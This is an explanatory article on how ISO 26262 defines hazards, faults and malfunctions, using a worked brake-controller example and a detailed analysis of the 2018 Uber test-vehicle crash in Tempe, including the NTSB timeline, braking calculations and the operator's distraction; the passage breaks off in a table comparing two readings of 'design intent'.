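# Automated driving crashes in which no component failed, and what they show about defining hazards as malfunctions

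## What do car safety standards mean by a hazard, a fault and a malfunction?

Functional safety is the branch of car engineering that deals with the dangers of electronics. Its main international standard, ISO 26262, is based on the idea that these dangers come from equipment going wrong. For example, a sensor dies or a program has a bug, and the airbag fires on the motorway or the brakes stay off. Some crashes of automated vehicles don't fit this description, because the parts appear to have done what engineers built them to do. One was the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Whether a crash like that involved a hazard, a fault or a defect depends on how those words are defined, and standards committees, crash investigators, prosecutors and vehicle regulators define them differently.

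ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, to road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in November 2011 and the second in December 2018, and had a further revision at working-draft stage in March 2026. Compliance is voluntary. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared ISO 26262 with five other standards in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, written for the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and called it the first comprehensive standard of its kind for cars. The second edition's vocabulary volume (ISO, 2018) limits the scope to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. An "item" is the system or combination of systems that engineers are analysing, which can range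 from an airbag with its crash sensor and controller to a whole automated vehicle.

### From harm to functional safety

The standards define these terms by building each definition on earlier ones. It helps to take them in order because a restriction in an early definition carries through to the later ones.

Harm is "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", a definition quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). Damage to property does not count, so a crash that damages only the car causes no harm in this sense.

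ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". The first four words are common across safety engineering, and they are the whole definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guidance for writers of safety standards. As Putze and colleagues point out, this general definition appears in a note in ISO 26262, which adds the cause for its own purposes. The standard defines malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent".

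An item therefore malfunctions if it stops doing what its designers intended or does something they did not intend. The definition has no obvious place for dangerous behaviour that they did intend. Schildbach (2018) concludes in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that functional safety covers hardware and software errors only where they lead to a deviation from intended behaviour, and that the safety of the intended behaviour itself is outside its scope.

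A hazard need not hurt anyone, as when brakes fail to respond on an empty road. The standard defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with an operational situation, which is any scenario that can occur during the vehicle's life. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) give the example of hitting a pedestrian, a possibility latent in all public traffic. It becomes a hazardous event when a vehicle behaves dangerously near a pedestrian, for example by not slowing down properly, and a loss when nobody controls the event in time. A loss is often still avoidable during a hazardous event. In an example from Czarnecki and Kuwajima's *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a car fails to brake behind a stopped vehicle, but the driver in front may avoid the collision by pulling away or changing lane.

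Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard gives no formula for combining them, but *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that raising either one must raise the risk. In practice, engineers grade each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation comes up) and controllability (whether people can still avoid the harm). Together, these grades determine how strict the development work must be.

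The standard defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Strictly speaking, Van Eikema Hommes was wrong to complain that the standard left the term undefined, but an engineer could understandably find the definition empty because it gives no numerical threshold and no procedure for finding one.

Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. Functional safety is narrower. It is the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. A car can therefore be functionally safe and still pose an unreasonable risk, if that risk comes from the electronics behaving as intended.

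### Faults, errors and failures

ISO 26262 treats hazards, faults and malfunctions as stages of a causal chain. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain for the sensors with which a car observes its surroundings. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a system, or part of it, to fail, such as a scratched camera lens, dead pixels or a weakening laser in a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light pulses). A fault may produce an error, which is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one. The error may lead to a failure, in which an intended behaviour stops. The chain can stop at any step, so a dead pixel in a corner of the image, for example, may never affect how the car drives.

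Perception researchers often use "fault" for fog, rain or glare as well, because these corrupt a sensor's output. Possenti and colleagues do this, but note that weather is not a fault of the sensor in the strict ISO sense. Software engineers sometimes put the error before the fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows another international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human mistake and the fault is how that mistake appears in the software. Readers of crash reports and standards will meet both orders.

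The definition of failure also changed between editions. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) gives the earlier wording, under which an element fails when it loses the ability "to perform a function as required". Since 2018 a failure has been the "termination of an intended behaviour", as Stolte and colleagues quote it. The change may have been only editorial, but the intended behaviour may include more than the designers wrote down as requirements, which makes it harder to check.

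Faults come from two kinds of source, and engineers fight them with different tools. Random hardware failures, in the standard's words as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports them, "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follow a probability distribution. Parts age, solder cracks, a memory cell flips. Nobody can say which car is next, but a manufacturer can estimate the rate and set a budget for it. The unit is the FIT, one failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. According to Schildbach, the permissible rate for the most critical hardware is 10 FIT. For a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, that comes to

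$$10 \times 10^{-9} \times 3 \times 10^{8} = 3$$

such failures a year across the fleet.

Systematic failures are "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. They have no meaningful rate, since every car with the same design behaves the same way in the same circumstances. All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out. Adding a second version of a program does not help much. Schildbach cites experiments in which independent teams wrote versions of the same program and tended to make the same mistakes. For automated driving, it matters a good deal whether specification errors count as systematic. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a text on protective control systems outside the car industry, counts errors of specification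 and design as systematic faults, and Schildbach likewise traces software errors to "erroneous requirements specifications or coding bugs".

### One brake controller, three ways to crash

An invented example makes the categories easier to hold on to. A car has an emergency brake controller. A radar measures the distance *d* to whatever is ahead, the controller divides it by the closing speed *v* to get the time to collision, and when that time drops below a threshold *T* the controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car is doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. From that speed it needs

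$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. With *T* at 1.5 seconds, braking starts 30 metres out and the car stops with 5 metres to spare.

- **A broken sensor.** The radar's receiver burns out and the controller gets the message that the road is clear. The burnt-out receiver is the fault, the false distance is the error, and the absence of braking is the failure. It is a random hardware failure, and the hazard is as clear as the standard could wish.
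- **A coding error.** The radar is fine, but the program converts the speed from kilometres per hour to metres per second twice over. It therefore takes 20 metres per second for about 5.6, and braking starts some 8 metres from the obstacle. The fault is systematic. Every car with this software will crash in the same way, and since the program departs from its own specification, this too is malfunctioning behaviour.
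- **An unwise threshold.** The radar works and the program is free of bugs. The specification sets *T* at 0.8 seconds, because the designers had seen too much needless braking for shadows and drink cans and wanted the controller to wait until it was sure. Braking starts 16 metres out, exactly as specified, and the car hits the stationary vehicle at 12 metres per second, about 43 km/h.

The third crash is difficult to classify. If specification errors count as systematic faults, the 0.8-second braking threshold may be a fault. But in ISO 26262, a fault is something that can make an item fail, and to fail is to stop behaving as intended. The controller behaved as intended if the intention was to brake at 0.8 seconds, but not if it was to prevent collisions. The classification therefore depends on what "design intent" includes, which engineers dispute. According to Putze and colleagues, ISO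 26262 deals with risks from items that do not comply with their specifications, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with risks from the specifications themselves.

### Why malfunction used to be enough

The definition suited the systems that ISO 26262 was developed around. These were systems in cars with human drivers, and Schildbach names airbags, stability control and emergency brake assistance as typical examples. The driver watched the road, worked out what was happening and decided what to do. An airbag controller's function was narrow, and for most such systems the right behaviour was easy to specify. Danger came chiefly from departures from that behaviour, such as an airbag firing for no reason or failing to deploy in a crash. Schildbach judges that for traditional systems like airbags and stability control, the question of whether the intended function was itself safe was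 trivial or of minor relevance.

The driver also served as the backup when a system failed. A comparison of the two editions (ISO, 2018) defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", and lists the driver first among them. A system that detected a fault in itself could usually switch off, because the driver could still control the car without, for example, stability control.

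The first edition "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, according to the summary by ISO (2011), which gives adaptive cruise control as one example of a function whose performance other standards cover. The second edition dropped that sentence but still covered only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so the deletion changed less than it might seem.

These definitions assume that a system that perfectly implements its design intent, including the measures to reduce risk, will be safe, as Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Van Eikema Hommes (2012) had already questioned this assumption in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, a set of slides for an industry meeting. The slides separated safety from reliability and noted that a system can be unsafe when no component fails, because "the required function may be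 unsafe". The 2016 comparison for NHTSA repeated the point about systems that interact dangerously while each performs its intended function. It also compared ISO 26262 with MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, which defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, regardless of cause. Under that definition, the 0.8-second threshold is a hazard whatever its designers intended.

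### When the system does the driving

A driver-assistance system, such as lane centring, steers, brakes or accelerates while a human remains responsible for watching the road. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the early stages of ISO 26262 to a generic lane-centring system. They derived 5 safety goals and 47 functional safety requirements, and listed another 26 safety requirements separately. The method can therefore at least produce requirements for a car that steers itself.

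An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, at least on some roads and in some conditions. ADSs start at Level 3 on the 0-to-5 scale of SAE International, an engineering society. From Level 4 upwards, as Stolte and colleagues note, the safety concept can no longer include the driver as a fallback. Switching the system off is no longer a safe response either, because a car moving at speed with nobody driving it is more dangerous than one with a damaged sensor. Test vehicles don't fit fully into either class, because the system under development may be an ADS while an employee behind the wheel, the vehicle operator, must take over when it errs.

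A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. That might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h, or the streets of a single city at any hour. Human drivers and pilots have always used judgement to keep their machines within such limits. Koopman and Widen argue that an ADS without a driver must do this unaided, declining any trip that would leave the domain and getting itself to safety if fog comes down partway through.

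The item now does the perceiving and deciding that the driver used to do. Developers have to settle in advance, in a requirement, a parameter or a set of training data, how it judges whether a shape by the kerb is a person, how long it waits before braking for something uncertain, and how much room it leaves a cyclist. They can settle these badly even if every component works. Schildbach warns that the number of requirements for such a vehicle "explodes, and may even become infinite". Nolte and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the surroundings, a practically open world in which developers cannot foresee every scenario. An incomplete specification, which would have been a lapse for an airbag controller, is therefore normal for an ADS.

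Suppose an ADS is driving and kills someone, although every sensor, processor and line of code meets its specification. The wording of the definition allows two answers to whether there was a hazard in ISO 26262's sense, depending on what the design intent includes. If the specification is the full record of that intent, nothing malfunctioned, so there was no hazard or hazardous event, and the vehicle was functionally safe when it killed someone. If the intent also includes not running people over, which any car designer would want, the same behaviour was unintended and the hazard was there all along.

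## What happened in Tempe, and did anything break?

On the night of Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe when an Uber test vehicle hit and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, which was driving at the time. Rafaela Vasquez, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), no self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before.

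The fullest public account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the US to find their causes, without assigning legal blame. Its investigators had the driving system's logs, video from inside and outside the car, and data from Volvo's built-in recorders.

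The road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg had started crossing from the central median. Decorative brick paving there looked like a path, but signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet (116 metres) further on. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber's fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times.

Uber's system worked only on routes the company had mapped in advance, but there it did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and traffic lights. The NTSB says the system was intended to provide Level 4 automation. It had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras to detect its surroundings. Uber allowed tests in Tempe at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), on urban and rural roads other than highways, in any light and in most weather. The test on Mill Avenue at ten o'clock that night was within all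 of those limits.

### The last six seconds

The table follows the NTSB timeline. "Other" was the system's label for an unknown object, and the "left lane" is the through lane to the left of the car's lane.

| Seconds from impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Actions and events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg for the first time |
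| −5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Lidar detects her; the system treats her as a new object |
| −4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | New classification, so no tracking history |
| −3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Classification unchanged, so some history is available |
| −3.8 to −2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | History disappears at every change |
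| −2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | New classification, so no history |
| −2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Classification unchanged |
| −1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | The system plans to steer round her on the right |
| −1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Steering round her is no longer possible; action suppression begins |
| −0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Action suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
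| −0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | 39 | – | – | Impact |
| +0.7 | 37 | – | – | Vasquez brakes |

The car began slowing about 2.5 seconds before impact because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to Herzberg. It may have begun to slow for her only in the last fifth of a second, but the investigators could not tell because of a communication delay.

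Some accounts of the crash give slightly different numbers because they rely on the NTSB's 2018 *Preliminary Report*. According to that report, the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed emergency braking, the threshold for an emergency was 6.5 m/s², and the system could not alert the operator. The final report changed the figures to 1.2 seconds and 7 m/s², and said the system did alert the operator, but too late to help.

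### Why the software never predicted a crossing

The radar detected Herzberg in time, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but the software never correctly predicted where she was going.

To forecast an object's path, the software first classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It did this by combining lidar, radar and camera data, ranking some sensors above others and favouring recent observations. It then assigned the object a goal based on its class. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Finally, it generated possible trajectories from the goal and the object's tracking history, meaning the object's previously recorded positions.

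Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and started again from a single position. A single position contains no information about movement, so the software usually predicted that Herzberg was standing still. If the classification then held for a moment, the software had a little history to use, but it also applied the goal assigned to that class, which for vehicles and bicycles was to travel along a lane. The forecasts therefore switched between an object standing in a neighbouring lane and one moving along it, neither of which would get in the car's way.

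Meanwhile Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB report, she covered roughly 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, at about 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Two recorded positions one second apart would have shown an object moving sideways towards the car's lane.

According to *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for AI-based safety-critical systems, the system could not predict her path correctly or warn of a collision because the path information was lost. That explanation fits most of the timeline, but it is harder to apply to the period from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. The classification stayed at "bicycle" for that whole second, and she would have walked about a metre and a half sideways, yet the software still predicted she would move along the left lane. It may have given the assigned goal more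 weight than the observed movement, although the NTSB cautions that prediction depended on many more factors than its timeline lists.

Recognising her as a pedestrian would have helped only partly. The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk, so it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing the road in the middle of a block. It might still have predicted such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed and direction, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal, treated them as static, and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

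Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, but it had left this situation out of the software's goals. It did train its vehicle operators, who served as the human backup, to watch for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told the investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way while testing.

### The rules for an emergency

Uber capped the system's braking at 7 m/s², or 0.71 g. It also capped jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, at 5 m/s³, so the system needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum it was allowed. Tempe police calculated that the car itself could brake harder, averaging 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road.

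In Uber's design, an emergency was a situation in which preventing a collision would take more braking, or a faster build-up, than these limits allowed. The system then followed a fixed procedure:

1. It withheld braking for one second. During this second, which Uber called action suppression, the system checked the hazard and calculated an alternative path, or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when it began.
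2. If the danger was still there afterwards, and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. It did not apply maximum braking merely to soften the crash.

It is hard to see how the car could have reached step 2 if a real obstacle stayed where it was. An emergency was defined as a situation that required more than the permitted braking, and after another second of approaching the same obstacle, the car would need to brake even harder. The system would brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second, for instance because the obstacle had moved. If a person remained in the way, the procedure ended with an alert and a gentle slowdown.

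Uber told the investigators that it introduced action suppression because its software, still in development, sometimes detected dangers that did not exist. The company was concerned that the car would respond to these false alarms with extreme manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern, since a car that brakes violently for no reason risks being hit from behind. Other vehicles had already hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that the company recorded in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, though the NTSB does not say whether needless braking contributed to any of them.

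Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, gave a less flattering explanation in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, writing that Uber's engineers had put passenger comfort ahead of public safety. The test cars had not carried passengers since November 2017, so comfort was at most a goal for the future service. The lawyers also had reason to shift attention from the operator to the company, since they were defending her.

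The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are to be expected. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, because this left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Uber expected her to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and not merely because the software had misclassified something. The one-second suppression gave her time to act, but she was supposed to have noticed the danger without any help from the software.

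### How much difference could braking have made?

The braking rules determined how the car used the remaining 1.2 seconds, though they did not cause the late recognition of danger. The following calculation is this reference's own and uses the speeds in the NTSB timeline. It ignores the delay between a braking command and the brakes' response, so the real results would have been somewhat worse.

At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Adding up the distance it travelled at the recorded speeds puts it about 22.2 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance it needed a constant deceleration of

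$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22.2} \approx 8.4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Avoiding the collision required a deceleration above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the roughly 9 m/s² that the car could manage. The collision was therefore unavoidable under Uber's settings, though the car could have barely avoided it, and only with instant full braking.

If the system had applied its permitted 7 m/s² at once, the speed at impact would have been

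$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22.2} \approx 7.9 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 18 mph. A car at that speed has about a fifth of the energy that it has at 39 mph. It would also have arrived some 0.4 seconds later, and Herzberg would have walked a further 70 centimetres or so. Whether that would have taken her clear of the car is impossible to say from these figures.

Braking could not begin at 7 m/s², however, because of the limit on its build-up. If deceleration grows from zero by 5 m/s² every second, the speed lost after *t* seconds is 2.5*t*². The car would have reached Herzberg after about 1.23 seconds, having lost

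$$2.5 \times 1.23^2 \approx 3.8 \text{ m/s}$$

and would have hit her at about 35 mph. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because the car was already slowing for its turn. Counting that deceleration as a head start brings the figure down to roughly 31 mph.

The recorded impact speed was 39 mph. Removing action suppression alone, probably the most striking part of the design, would have reduced that by only 4 to 8 mph. The slow build-up of braking added more to the impact speed. To stop within both limits, the system would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when it was still forecasting a bicycle travelling along the next lane, clear of the car.

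By the end of the second in which braking was suppressed, the car could no longer stop in time. It was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 40.5 mph, so stopping would have required a deceleration of nearly five times gravity.

### Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 had left the factory with driver-assistance systems that might have done better. One, which Volvo sold as City Safety, could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision ahead, and brake if the driver did not respond, which is called automatic emergency braking (AEB). All of Volvo's driver-assistance systems worked when a human was driving the test car, but they switched off automatically when the operator engaged Uber's system. Volvo had made this possible by giving Uber access to them.

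Both companies considered the two sets of systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the brake module to choose between two braking commands, and the car had no rule for which to follow if Volvo's AEB and Uber's software both issued one. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document behind the main report, gives the same two reasons. These were real engineering problems, but Uber and Volvo dealt with both before testing resumed that December.

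Volvo later simulated how its systems would have responded. Its engineers used the video to create 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, assuming in each that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the simulation, the car detected at 50 metres that she was on a collision path. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and automatic braking 1.4 seconds before. With no reaction from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

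These results need some caution. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but Uber's software had failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle at night. Volvo also had an interest in the result. The simulated outcome is also hard to reconcile with the published limits of City Safety. The NTSB states that the system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and a reduction of 28 mph would have left it at about 15 mph, not below 10.

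Physical tests give the claim more support. Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In earlier tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a different 2017 Volvo with the same generation of technology, the S90, travelled at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) and avoided an adult pedestrian crossing its path, though the Tempe car was going faster than that.

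The NTSB concluded that the factory systems might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. It also judged that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the equipment it had replaced. The calculation above suggests why. Volvo's AEB could brake even when braking would only make a crash less severe, and it could brake harder than 0.71 g. In the simulation it started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, when Uber's software was still planning to steer around an unknown object.

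### What the operator was doing

Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The company banned phone use while driving.

The inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez's eyes but not what she was looking at. Before setting out, she had put a phone at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards that spot 34% of the time. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of Mill Avenue. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted 5 seconds.

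Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators recorded problems. But the tablet's data showed that she had last used it 19 minutes before the crash and that it had displayed nothing since then that needed a response. Streaming records showed that her account was playing a television show continuously from 9.16 to 9.59 pm, which covers the whole trip. Sperling's *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu* (2018) reports that Tempe police identified the show as *The Voice*, on Hulu, and said she looked up half a second before the crash. The NTSB puts it at about one second.

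Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, call the claim that she was watching a show demonstrably false and say she was doing what Uber had instructed her to do. Streaming records alone cannot show whether she was watching, because a show can play with nobody looking at it. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that she was visually distracted by the phone, and video shows her long downward glances, whatever she was looking at.

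The operator could have seen Herzberg. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the widely seen dashcam footage, where Herzberg appears out of the darkness only about two seconds before impact. When police repeated the scene with the test car at 5 mph, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB allowed that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg while the car was in the bend before the crash site, but the car came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from there the view was clear. The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond in time.

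Other operators also struggled with the job. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retrained nine and dismissed nine. One of those dismissed had designed the poster in the Tempe garage that warned operators not to touch their phones. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the system's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person. Two of the dismissed operators, including the poster's designer, told Wired that they would never have taken the photos they were fired for if a colleague had still been in the car.

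The NTSB's finding on probable cause centred on the operator's distraction, and prosecutors later charged her but not Uber. The important technical point is that Uber's emergency procedure depended on an attentive human, and the operator was distracted that night.

### Looking for a broken part

The operator's inattention explains why nobody stopped the car, but not why it needed to be stopped. A failed component would be the obvious cause to look for.

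The investigators examined the Volvo's brakes, lights, suspension, electrical system, wheels and tyres, and found no defect that could have affected its performance. The car had no outstanding recalls. The NTSB excluded the car's mechanical condition as a factor in the crash. Uber had recalibrated the sensors on 13 March, five days before the crash, and video shows Vasquez doing the routine inspection before she set off.

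The automated driving system also gave no sign of failure. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* stated that all aspects of it "were operating normally" and that there were "no faults or diagnostic messages". The final report says only that the system "did not report any sensor or system failures during the crash trip". This describes the evidence better, because a system can report only the failures its designers equipped it to detect. A coding error that produced plausible but wrong output might leave no message.

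Earlier in the trip, nineteen minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging. She took over and engaged it again ten seconds later. The NTSB does not give the reason for the disengagement. One can follow a sensor error or a system fault, but it also happens routinely when a car is approaching the edge of the mapped area. The routine explanation is more likely because the logs contained no failures for the trip.

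Most of this evidence came from Uber, which had a great deal to lose. Kratter and Morrison accuse the Tempe police of relying on the company's unverified claims. The NTSB also depended on Uber's data, but its investigators examined a playback of the sensor output themselves. They also compared Uber's record of the car's movements with data from Volvo's separate recorders and found the two consistent. That comparison covers speed and braking, but not what happened inside the perception software, for which Uber's logs are the only record.

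The behaviour in those logs at least matches the rules, and no hidden fault is needed to explain it. The software discarded the tracking history when the classification changed, as Uber had designed it to. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, delayed braking for one second, and then slowed gently because hard braking could no longer prevent the collision.

The misclassification is less clear. The system could recognise pedestrians, but in 5.6 seconds it never recognised this one. In one passage the NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk, but the rules it describes link crosswalks to a pedestrian's goal, not to whether the system recognises a pedestrian. Elsewhere it says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. It never establishes why the software classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It treats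 the error as one of the system's "functional limitations" and identifies no damaged sensor or coding mistake as its cause.

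## Was the Tempe crash a malfunction under ISO 26262?

According to the logs from the Tempe crash, the automated driving system followed the rules Uber's engineers had written, and investigators found no broken part. Whether it malfunctioned under ISO 26262 depends on the meaning of "design intent" in the standard's definition of malfunctioning behaviour.

### Did the standard apply to a test vehicle?

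The Tempe crash was almost certainly not a malfunction under ISO 26262, so this section does not find that Uber broke a rule. The standard was also voluntary. Its first edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), was current at the time of the crash, and ISO did not withdraw it until December 2018. That edition is for systems "installed in series production passenger cars". Uber's automated driving system (ADS) was not in series production, but was unfinished software in a fleet of test cars, 40 of them in Tempe.

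ISO 26262 probably does not cover Uber's system. Its wording could be read to include the system, because Uber installed it in a Volvo XC90, a series production car. But that reading would also include every research prototype installed in a production car, which the committee is very unlikely to have intended.

*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition of ISO 26262, fits the crash no better. ISO published it nine months after the crash, and its scope clause exempts systems "already under development prior to the publication date". The first edition had the same exemption, according to the text published by BSI, the British standards body. Uber could not have used that exemption, because it set up its Advanced Technologies Group only in 2015, after that edition was published.

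The standard was still relevant in a looser sense, because it covers development from the first description of a function onwards. A company that hoped to sell an ADS one day therefore had reason to follow it long before it had a product. As late as November 2019, the NTSB noted that every production-level automated vehicle on public roads still needed a person to monitor the road or take over.

The conceptual question is therefore whether the definition of a malfunction would cover the Uber car's behavior in a production car.

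### Two readings of "design intent"

On a narrow reading, design intent means the requirements, parameters and rules that the engineers specified. Uber's engineers intended the system to withhold braking for one second in an emergency, and it did. Schildbach, writing the month after the crash, reads the standard this way when he excludes the safety of intended behaviour from its scope.

On a wide reading, design intent means the system's purpose, which for an ADS is to drive without hitting people. Uber did not intend the car to hit a pedestrian at 39 mph, so withholding the brakes would count as contributing to unintended behaviour, and the crash as a malfunction.

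The wording of the standards mostly favours the narrow reading. According to Putze and colleagues, ISO 21448, the companion standard on the safety of intended functions, defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality". The second edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), also still excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as specified. The sentence stating this exclusion was removed only from the vocabulary volume. It remains in the volume on the concept phase, when engineers look for hazards.

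A further clue is the assumption that Koopman and Widen identify behind the standard, that a system which perfectly implements its design intent will be safe. On the wide reading, this could hardly be false, because a car that perfectly implements an intent to hit nobody will hit nobody. The assumption is only worth questioning if a system could implement its design intent perfectly and still be dangerous.

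The best argument for the wide reading is the order in which engineers work. According to Schildbach, they begin with an item definition, which describes the function at the level of the vehicle and leaves out the hardware and software. From this they list possible malfunctions, rate the dangers and set safety goals. They write detailed technical requirements later. The item definition therefore has no one-second timer and may state only that the car brakes for obstacles in its path. A car that drives into somebody has departed from that statement, regardless of any timer specified later.

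So the specification consists of documents at different levels of detail, and a detailed rule can contradict a more general one. A more modest form of the wide reading therefore takes design intent to be whatever the item definition records. This doesn't settle the Tempe case, because an item definition also records the system's limits, and Uber could have written there that the ADS leaves emergencies to the vehicle operator. The documents would then have been consistent. The NTSB describes Uber's rules in detail but quotes no item definition, and it found that the company had no formal safety plan.

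### The five elements

Strictly, only an item can malfunction, and the item here is either the ADS or the whole car. A wrong label inside the perception software is not behaviour of the item, unlike driving on towards a pedestrian. The table therefore shows whether each element made the car depart from its design intent.

| Element | Narrow reading: intent is the specification | Wide reading: intent is to drive without hitting people |
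|---|---|---|
| Unstable classification | Undecided; depends on how reliable the specification required the labels to be | Malfunction |
| Discarded tracking history | No malfunction | Malfunction |
| No goal of crossing mid-block | No malfunction, because there was no requirement to depart from | Malfunction by omission |
| Action suppression, with no braking to soften a crash | No malfunction | Malfunction, although the suppression also had a safety purpose |
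| Disabled Volvo systems | No malfunction | Malfunction of the car as a whole, but not of Volvo's systems |

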